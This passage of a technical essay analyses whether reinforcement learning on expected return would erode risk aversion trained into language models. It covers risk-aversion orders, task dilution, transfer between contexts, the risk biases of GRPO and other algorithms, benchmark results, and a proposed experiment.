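The calculation changes if the premium grows in proportion to σ instead of σ². Economists call these cases first-order and second-order risk aversion, respectively, terms from Segal and Spivak's *First order versus second order risk aversion* (1990). When all the outcomes of a zero-mean risk are multiplied by a small factor t, the premium is proportional to t for a first-order risk-averse agent and to t² for a second-order one. Pratt's formula implies that CARA agents are second-order risk-averse.

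*First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (Segal and Spivak, 1996) shows that first-order risk aversion requires a kink in some of the agent's local utility functions. Each of these functions approximates how the agent ranks gambles close to a particular gamble. A simple example is an agent whose utility falls by 2 units for each dollar lost and rises by 1 unit for each dollar won. An even bet to win or lose t dollars then has a risk premium of t/4, whatever the size of t. But if a sure gain moves the agent well away from the kink, it becomes risk-neutral about small bets.

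Rank-dependent utility gives first-order risk aversion without a fixed kink in the utility function. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives extra weight to the bad ones. The table compares a CARA agent with an agent that values money linearly but gives the worse half of outcomes 60% of the weight. The CARA premiums are calculated with Pratt's approximation.

| Half chance of | CARA premium | Plays needed | Rank-dependent premium | Plays needed |
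|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12.50 | 16 | $10.00 | 25 |
| $20 | $0.50 | 400 | $2.00 | 25 |
| $2 | $0.005 | 40,000 | $0.20 | 25 |

Tail-based measures behave the same way. For a normally distributed return, the average of the worst tenth lies 1.75 standard deviations (σ) below the mean. An agent that puts 10% of the weight on this average and 90% on the mean has a premium of about 0.175σ. That premium becomes distinguishable from noise after about 32 plays, whatever the stake.

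On small gambles, training can therefore reduce first-order risk aversion more easily than a CARA agent's risk aversion. The CARA agent is almost risk-neutral there, so training has little to correct and only weak evidence against its remaining caution. This difference does not hold on large gambles. In the table, the CARA agent's premium for the half chance of $100 is larger than the rank-dependent agent's, and training would need fewer plays to detect it.

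Current language models may be closer to the first-order pattern. In the risk benchmark mentioned earlier, two models' premiums, as a share of a gamble's average value, only tripled between the lowest and highest stakes, while a CARA agent's would have changed far more. For a half chance of a prize, a premium of 5% of the average value takes 400 plays to detect at any stake. A smooth utility function that leaves out existing wealth could produce percentages similar to those in the benchmark, so the benchmark results do not prove that the models' preferences have a kink.

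### Dilution across tasks

Tasks without a conflict dilute the push, as in the earlier mix of gambles and mathematics problems, so training takes proportionally longer. If only 5% of the tasks contain a conflict, a policy that starts out gambling 2% of the time needs about 11,400 units of training on the whole mixture before it gambles half the time, compared with 568 on the conflict tasks alone. If only 1% of the tasks contain a conflict, it needs about 57,000. Like the slow decay near a shallow peak, this is a delay that a long enough run overcomes.

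The share of gambles among the tasks that give any training signal can rise during training. Suppose 5% of tasks offer gambles and the rest are mathematics problems. Suppose also that 62% of the groups of responses to the mathematics problems earn identical rewards, as happened late in the *EP-GRPO* run, and so give no signal. If the policy still gambles often enough for its choices to vary, gambles then make up about 12% of the tasks that give a signal. A developer who replaced the uninformative groups with new ones would raise the number of gambles in each batch accordingly.

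The optimizer can also undo some of the dilution. Adam, the standard choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. If a parameter affects only gambles, its gradients are small on average, so Adam enlarges its steps. If the parameter also affects mathematics problems, their gradients largely determine the scaling, and the gambles stay diluted. Razin and colleagues note that when some prompts had vanishing gradients, Adam enlarged the gradient of the batch as a whole, but those prompts still contributed very little of it.

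### Shared and context-specific change

Few tasks may have a conflict, but training on them can also change behavior in other tasks. To a first approximation, when training changes the log-odds of gambling in one task, the change in another depends on how much the two tasks rely on the same parameters. If they share no parameters, training on one does not affect the other.

A simple model shows how variety in training affects this. Let the log-odds of gambling in each context be the sum of a shared number and a number specific to that context, both with the same learning rate. If training covers K contexts equally often, the shared number receives a push from all of them, while each specific number receives a push only 1/K of the time. An untrained context then shifts K/(K + 1) times as far as a trained one. Suppose the policy starts out gambling 2% of the time everywhere, and training continues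 until it gambles half the time in the trained contexts:

| Trained contexts | Probability of gambling in an untrained context |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 41% |

If there is only one trained context and its specific number is learned nine times as fast as the shared one, the probability in untrained contexts rises only to about 3%. We can't tell from the model which case applies to a large network, but it explains why training on many varied conflict tasks could reduce caution elsewhere more than the same number of episodes in a single trading simulation.

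*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion for explicit reasoning about reward. In its simulations, more varied training environments made this general pattern more likely to displace environment-specific habits, provided that it helped on average and transferred at least as well as those habits. Choosing the option with the highest average return is also a general pattern, since it works in every task that training scores by expected return. One commenter on the post suggested the opposite, that context-specific drives might be easier to learn because they make the most effective strategies in that context more salient.

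An AI trained on simulated portfolios can stay cautious with its own money if, like the hedge fund traders, it treats that money differently from other people's. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes language models in terms of cognitive patterns that particular contexts may activate. On this view, the training would directly change only the pattern for managing a client's money. The pattern for the AI's own money could still change if the two patterns share parameters, as the experiment with Alice and Bob suggests.

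There is evidence that reinforcement learning on one set of situations can change a model's character more widely, but the extent varies between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate an OpenAI result in which training on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour more broadly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, and its scores on those traits improved in domains outside the training set. The effects were much weaker in two other models. The researchers attribute this to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

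A run of that size produces 51,200 responses. If 5% of them came from choices between the $40 and the gamble, those 2,560 responses would be enough for the push to exceed the noise in a policy that gambles 2% of the time, but far too few in one that gambles 0.1% of the time. Even in the first case, a developer would have to test the model on other gambles to see whether the change had spread, as the RiskAverseOOD benchmark does for caution learned at low stakes.

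## What real algorithms and experiments show

The pessimistic argument's third premise is that training follows the expected-return gradient. Practical algorithms often depart from that gradient, and some favour safe or risky options without being designed to. Most experiments on risk have compared different objectives or trained models to be cautious, so they provide only indirect evidence about what happens to a cautious model when it is trained on expected return.

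### Learning rules with a built-in attitude to risk

Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, studied learners that do not know the odds. Such a learner picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, receives a payoff and adjusts the probabilities. Oyarzun and Sarin call a learning rule monotonically risk-averse if, on average, it never makes the safest actions less likely. The safest actions are those that second-order dominate all the others.

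They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it meets two conditions. First, if every action paid the same amount, the probability of choosing each action would stay the same on average. Second, the new probability of each action the learner did not take must be a convex function of the payoff the learner received, meaning its graph never bends downwards.

For a choice between a sure amount s and a gamble X, the first condition makes the average change in the probability of taking the sure amount equal to

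p × (E[g(X)] − g(s)),

where p is the probability of gambling and g(x) is the new probability of taking the sure amount after a gamble pays x. If g is a straight line, only the gamble's average matters. If g is convex, spreading out the gamble's payoffs raises E[g(X)], which makes the sure amount more likely.

A rule that Roth and Erev proposed in 1995 has a convex g. It adds each payoff to a running total for the action that earned it, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their totals. If both totals are 100, then g(x) = 100/(200 + x), and the rule treats a 50% chance of $100 like a sure $40, because g(40) equals the average of g(0) and g(100). Once both totals reach 1,000, it treats that gamble like a sure $48.78. Each payoff then changes the proportions less, so the rule becomes less risk-averse with experience, even without training against risk aversion.

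Cross's (1973) rule has a straight-line g and is risk-neutral. It rescales each payoff to between 0 and 1, then moves the chosen action's probability that fraction of the way to 1. REINFORCE with small steps resembles Cross's rule, because it changes the log-odds in proportion to the payoff. Replacing the payoff in Cross's rule with its CARA utility, suitably rescaled, makes the rule favour the action with the higher expected utility. Oyarzun and Sarin prove that such a rule will very probably settle on that action if it learns slowly enough.

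Algorithms that estimate the value of each action can also have a built-in attitude to risk. The usual method moves an estimate V towards each new payoff by a fraction of the difference. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, studied learners that react differently to payoffs above and below their estimate. Suppose a shortfall moves the estimate 1.5 times as far as an equally large surplus. For a half chance of $100, the average movement is zero when

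1.5 × V = 100 − V,

so the estimate settles at $40. Beggs proves that such estimates converge to a generalized kind of certainty equivalent. Unlike the caution in Roth and Erev's rule, this caution does not fade, because more experience only makes the estimate of $40 more precise. A developer who used this method would be training a risk-averse agent even though the rewards were ordinary dollars.

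### When bad luck stops the sampling

Some algorithms become cautious because of the data they collect. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, studied ε-greedy learning, which records each action's average payoff so far. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random.

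Suppose the choice is between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and the first gamble loses. The gamble's recorded average is now $0, so the algorithm takes the sure $50 and gambles again only when it explores. If ε is 1/t in round t, it will gamble about 2.3 times, on average, between rounds 10 and 1,000. If the first gamble had won, the algorithm would have kept gambling, and the gamble's inflated average of $100 would soon have fallen towards $50. The algorithm therefore corrects overestimates of the gamble faster than underestimates.

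Haupt and Narayanan prove that, because of this asymmetry, the algorithm's probability of choosing a sure amount over gambles with the same average payoff approaches one. The theorem assumes that the gambles' payoffs are symmetric and continuous, and that exploration fades to zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring altogether. In simulations where none of the equally good options was certain, the algorithm still chose the safer ones more often, though not always.

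The bias can outweigh a difference in average reward, but only until the algorithm learns which option has the higher average. In one simulation, the algorithm took the safe option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds, although the risky one had a higher average reward. This caution comes from mistaken estimates, whereas in a survival bandit caution can be the best way to maximize the total reward.

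Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. One divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that action, so payoffs from rarely chosen actions count for more. This makes the algorithm risk-neutral between a sure amount and one gamble if it explores enough, but it became risk-averse again in a simulation with a third, worse option. Dividing by the full probability makes the estimates unbiased, but it also makes the algorithm favour risk. The other correction adds a bonus to the estimates of actions the algorithm has rarely tried. It works for any number of equally good options if the bonus is large enough.

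These results apply to algorithms that choose by comparing a stored average return for each action. REINFORCE doesn't store these averages, and even after a run of bad luck, its average update favours the action with the higher average return. Results from ε-greedy learning are therefore weak evidence that language models, which developers usually train with policy gradients, will become or stay cautious.

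### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO is a policy-gradient method that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the division, which changes the weight of each reward, also changes the objective, while the subtraction does not. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so whether training follows the expected return can depend on which variant a developer picks.

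Consider a group of eight responses in which one earns X and the other seven earn nothing. The average is X/8, so the winner is 7X/8 above it. The variance is

⅛ × (7X/8)² + ⅞ × (X/8)² = 7X²/64,

and the standard deviation is √7 × X/8. Dividing 7X/8 by this gives the winner an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether X is $100 or $1 million. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves the general rule that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. Some implementations use the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does. The winner's advantage is then 2.47, which is also independent of X.

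In a group of eight responses, every advantage lies between −2.65 and 2.65, so very large wins and losses count for much less than their size would suggest. The table shows the effect when four responses take a sure $40 and the other four gamble. The last two columns show the sum of the four gambling responses' advantages, averaged over all possible outcomes. When this average is positive, training pushes the policy towards gambling.

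| Gamble | Average payoff | Total without division | Total with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chance of $100 | $50.00 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1% chance of $5,000 | $50.00 | 20 | −3.8 |
| 99% chance of $50, 1% chance of losing $5,000 | −$0.50 | −81 | 3.8 |

In the second row, dividing by the standard deviation reverses the push. Four gambles produce no win 96% of the time, and the sure $40 then looks better. When a win occurs, it raises the standard deviation so much that dividing by it leaves the win too small to offset all the groups without one. In the third row, the division likewise gives a rare disaster too little weight, so training pushes the policy towards a gamble that loses money on average.

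GRPO's division discourages long shots but encourages gambles with a small chance of a very large loss, so it is not a general form of risk aversion. It barely changes the break-even point for gambles with evenly balanced payoffs. By symmetry, a 50% chance of $100 still breaks even against a sure $50, so training still pushes a policy that prefers a sure $40 towards the gamble.

The effect is strongest in groups of two. *GradAlign* (2026) explains that dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the difference between the two rewards and leaves only its sign. A 60% chance of $41 would beat a sure $40 because it pays more in six comparisons out of ten, even though it averages only $24.60. In very large groups, the standard deviation hardly changes from one group to the next, so the expected update again points in the direction of the expected-return gradient. For the 1% chance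 of $5,000, with half the responses gambling, this requires about a thousand responses per group.

Distortions of this kind also appear in trained language models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a bonus for diverse answers and predicts the balance between two answers at which training should settle. For groups of four, the prediction was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695. This shows that such calculations can predict where a real training run ends, although the experiment did not involve gambles.

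The division also affects how much each task counts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets about the same advantages as one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its experiments with finely graded rewards, training improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe trajectories, warns that the division can distort training when the size of a reward expresses its priority. The division gives less weight to groups whose rewards vary widely, which can include groups where safety is at stake.

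For a policy with CARA utility, this division changes which gambles influence training most. A choice between $400 and a 50% chance of $1,000 would otherwise push the policy 100 times as hard as a choice between $4 and a 50% chance of $10, but the division makes them push equally hard. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 already gambles in the smaller choice, so the division increases the influence of choices where the agent already gambles, relative to those that would change its behaviour.

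*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that, in the limit of large groups, the advantage for two answers with fixed rewards depends only on which reward is higher and how often the policy gives each answer. A policy choosing between a sure $50 and a sure $49 would therefore get the same push toward the $50 as one choosing between a sure $50 and a sure $1, if both chose the $50 equally often.

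A separate bias comes from the group average. Groups with identical rewards give no signal, so the policy learns only from the others. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this selection distorts the average. For example, if a model solves a problem 2% of the time, groups of eight that contain at least one success have an average success rate of 13%, so a correct answer seems less exceptional than it is. The paper also proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

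These effects create no conflict over risk in pass-or-fail tasks, where GRPO still increases the probability of success, as Davis and Recht showed. Other algorithms divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of experience instead of a group. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this also changes the direction of the gradient, and small batches make the standard deviation noisy.

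### Clipped rewards

Developers sometimes clip rewards, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit, to stop one extreme reward from dominating an update. An upper limit makes the trained policy more cautious. With a limit of $60, the half chance of $100 counts as a half chance of $60, which averages $30, so training pushes the policy towards the sure $40. The two options break even when the limit is $80.

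Oyarzun and Sarin note that passing payoffs through an increasing, concave function keeps a risk-averse rule risk-averse. Capping payoffs has a similar effect, but it makes the agent indifferent between all payoffs above the cap and leaves a risk-neutral rule risk-neutral below it. A cap is therefore a crude substitute for CARA utility, whose slope falls gradually.

A lower limit has the opposite effect. A gamble with a 90% chance of $50 and a 10% chance of losing $200 averages $25, but if clipping reduces the loss to $10, the average rises to $44 and training favours the gamble over the sure $40. Clipping at both ends, like GRPO's division, weakens the influence of rare prizes and rare disasters.

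The timing of rewards matters too. A limit of $60 on each reward would not affect a prize paid in ten instalments of $10, so the agent could still learn to gamble for it. To make an agent cautious about its total winnings, the developer would have to limit the total return for the episode.

### Caution in simulated control tasks

Experiments that compare risk-averse and risk-neutral objectives show how much risk aversion lowers average return in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2021) tested a risk-averse planning method in three simulated domains. The method uses a model of the environment and maximizes the average return minus a multiple of the return's variance, which approximates the entropic objective. For both the risk-averse and the risk-neutral objective, they trained one version that fixed its actions in advance and another that reacted to events.

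In the navigation task, an agent had to cross a plane to reach a goal, with a zone of unpredictable movement in between. The risk-neutral reactive policy went through the zone and had the highest average return of the four policies. The risk-averse policies went around it, which gave them somewhat lower average returns and a much narrower spread. This is the conflict that the pessimistic argument describes. Further training on expected return would reward a cautious policy for moving back into the zone.

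In the other two tasks, however, the risk-averse policies had both a narrower spread of returns and a higher average return. In one, the agent controlled the flow of water between five reservoirs under random rainfall, with heavy penalties for overflow. In the other, it heated five rooms and was penalized whenever one became too cold. The risk-averse policies kept the water lower and the rooms warmer, while the risk-neutral heating policies saved energy by keeping rooms close to the minimum temperature and often incurred the penalty.

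No policy can have a higher average return than the mean-optimal one, so the risk-neutral method failed to find that policy in these two tasks. Patton and colleagues attribute the result to the large penalties outside the safe range. Those penalties explain why caution raised the average return, but not why a method designed to maximize that average did worse. The result is therefore evidence that the average was hard to optimize, and doesn't show that caution and expected return agree at the true optimum. Exact gradient ascent with small steps never lowers the average return, so if it had started from the cautious policy, it could not have ended at the worse risk-neutral one. It might still have found a better policy that took more risk.

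Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found a similar benefit in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among randomly placed obstacles. Their method sorts the episodes in each batch by return and gives the worse ones more weight. At the setting they used most, an episode at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th. This setting achieved a higher total reward and fewer accidents than two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, in five of six environments. A milder setting did so in the sixth.

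Markowitz and colleagues attribute part of the gain to exploration, because emphasizing bad episodes kept the policy's actions more varied. Exploration cannot be the whole explanation, since another algorithm they tested had more varied actions but earned less. They also suggest that the method keeps training focused on whatever the policy currently does worst. Some of the advantage over PPO may be unrelated to risk, because their version of PPO's update rule also performed better than the original. But the pessimistic weighting still beat ordinary weighting when both used the new rule.

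Other experiments found the opposite effect on exploration. In the cliff-walking task of Maddison and colleagues, risk-seeking objectives led to more exploration, and Nass and colleagues found that risk-averse updates reduced it. Risk-averse training can therefore help or hinder the search for a high average return, depending on the method and the task. Where it helps, developers have a reason to use it even if they care only about the average. They might still switch to expected return at the end of training, when exploration matters less, which would bring back the push towards risk.

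*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) also compares the two kinds of objective, this time in language models. It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback to concentrate on the worst outcomes. On the prompts that tended to produce the lowest rewards, risk-averse training led to a higher average reward than ordinary training and the other methods tested. The risk here is that a response will be harmful or badly written, so the result does not show how either model would choose between a sure sum and a gamble.

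### Risk attitudes before and after training

The most direct measurements of changing risk attitudes in language models come from RiskAverseOOD, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. In the tests, a safe option called "Cooperate" offered a better chance of a smaller payment, and a model following CARA with α = 0.01 would always have chosen it.

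| Method used at low stakes | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with tied options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs. The gap between 99.6% and 70% suggests that models can learn to recognize the right reasoning more reliably than they learn to choose accordingly, although scoring a pair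 of finished answers is also easier.

These figures show that training can greatly change a model's attitude to risk, but they don't show whether later reinforcement learning would reverse the change. The 2% baseline also doesn't show that earlier reinforcement learning removed any caution, because there is no comparable measurement from before that training.

Dhoot and colleagues also gave their models Anthropic-style questionnaires, written by language models, before and after training. After learning the cautious character, the two Gemma models and the larger Qwen model expressed more risk aversion and less interest in taking risks. Their choices changed too. The researchers altered the benchmark's format, for example by embedding the choice in a longer task or replacing numerical odds with words. On four groups of these questions, the best cautious Qwen models made the CARA choice 90%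 and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the benchmark did as well as the cautious ones or better.

The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma models hardly changed over the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply. If models can become cautious this abruptly, they might also lose that caution abruptly, so a few measurements early in a later training run would not show that it had survived.

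*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares instructions, examples in the prompt and further training as ways to make a model follow a chosen utility function. Instructions and examples moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was unstable and weakened on new gambles. Only imitation training and direct preference optimization produced a stable change. An experiment on whether caution survives expected-return training should therefore start with a model that has been trained to be cautious, because a prompt that asks for caution may lose its effect for reasons unrelated to expected return.

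### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have made a language model risk-averse, then trained it on expected return and tracked its attitude to risk during that training. The methods for such a study exist. Zhang et al. and Dhoot et al. have shown how to make models cautious and how to test them, and ordinary reinforcement learning software can be used for the expected-return training.

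The experiment could begin with a model trained to follow CARA at α = 0.01. The researchers would offer it choices between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $100, with the sure amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. They would run every gamble it chose and reward it with one point per $100 received. In the main test, they should use GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that the updates follow the expected return. A second test, with the division restored and some rare prizes and rare losses added to the gambles, would show how much the usual algorithm changes the result.

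The main measurement would be the lowest sure amount that the model prefers to the gamble. It should start near $37.99 and, if the pessimistic argument is right, rise towards $50 and stop there. If it rose well past $50, the model would have become risk-seeking, turning down sure amounts larger than the gamble's average payoff. A test with only one sure amount, such as $40, could not distinguish risk-seeking from risk-neutrality.

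Comparison groups are essential because a model may forget its caution during any further training. Qwen3-8B took the risky option in nearly all of the astronomical gambles before Zhang and colleagues trained it, so a model that merely drifted back to its old habits would look as if expected-return training had made it risk-neutral. Three other copies of the cautious model could help to separate the causes:

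- One copy would train on choices in which the sure amount always equals the gamble's average. Any loss of caution would then come from forgetting, noise or other side effects, since the expected-return gradient is zero.
- Another would train on mathematics problems graded pass or fail, to test whether ordinary training without a conflict preserves caution.
- The last would face the original gambles but earn points equal to 100 times the CARA utility of the money received, so training should keep its switching point near $37.99.

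The starting model should not be too consistent in its choices. If it gambled on only 0.1% of the offers just below $50, it would learn about them too slowly for a short run to reveal anything. A policy that gambles 20% of the time when the alternative is $40 is much easier to study. By the earlier formula for noise, the accumulated push would equal the random variation after about 130 such choices and reach five times that variation after about 3,200. Researchers could also record the model's probability of gambling, since the log-odds can move a long way before the choices visibly change.

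The tests should include gambles unlike those in training. Some should use prizes of $10 or $1,000, since a CARA agent's risk premium grows quickly with the stakes, and some should describe the odds in words. Others should have the model invest a client's money or spend its own. If training changed its choices only with the client's money, the model would have learned the distinction that hedge fund traders make, and it could still be risk-averse in resources. The astronomical gambles from RiskAverseOOD would test whether a loss of risk aversion at low stakes extends to the choices that matter most for safety.

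A second experiment could replace the gambles with realistic capability training, such as running simulated businesses for profit. Its result would be harder to interpret because the researchers would not know the exact odds of each decision. They could estimate the pressure on caution with Trait Selection Decomposition, or by comparing the average rewards of cautious and bold responses to the same prompt. They could then check whether the estimate predicted the change in the model's choices. It would be important to repeat both experiments with several random seeds and model families, because Gemma and Qwen responded so differently to the same training in caution.
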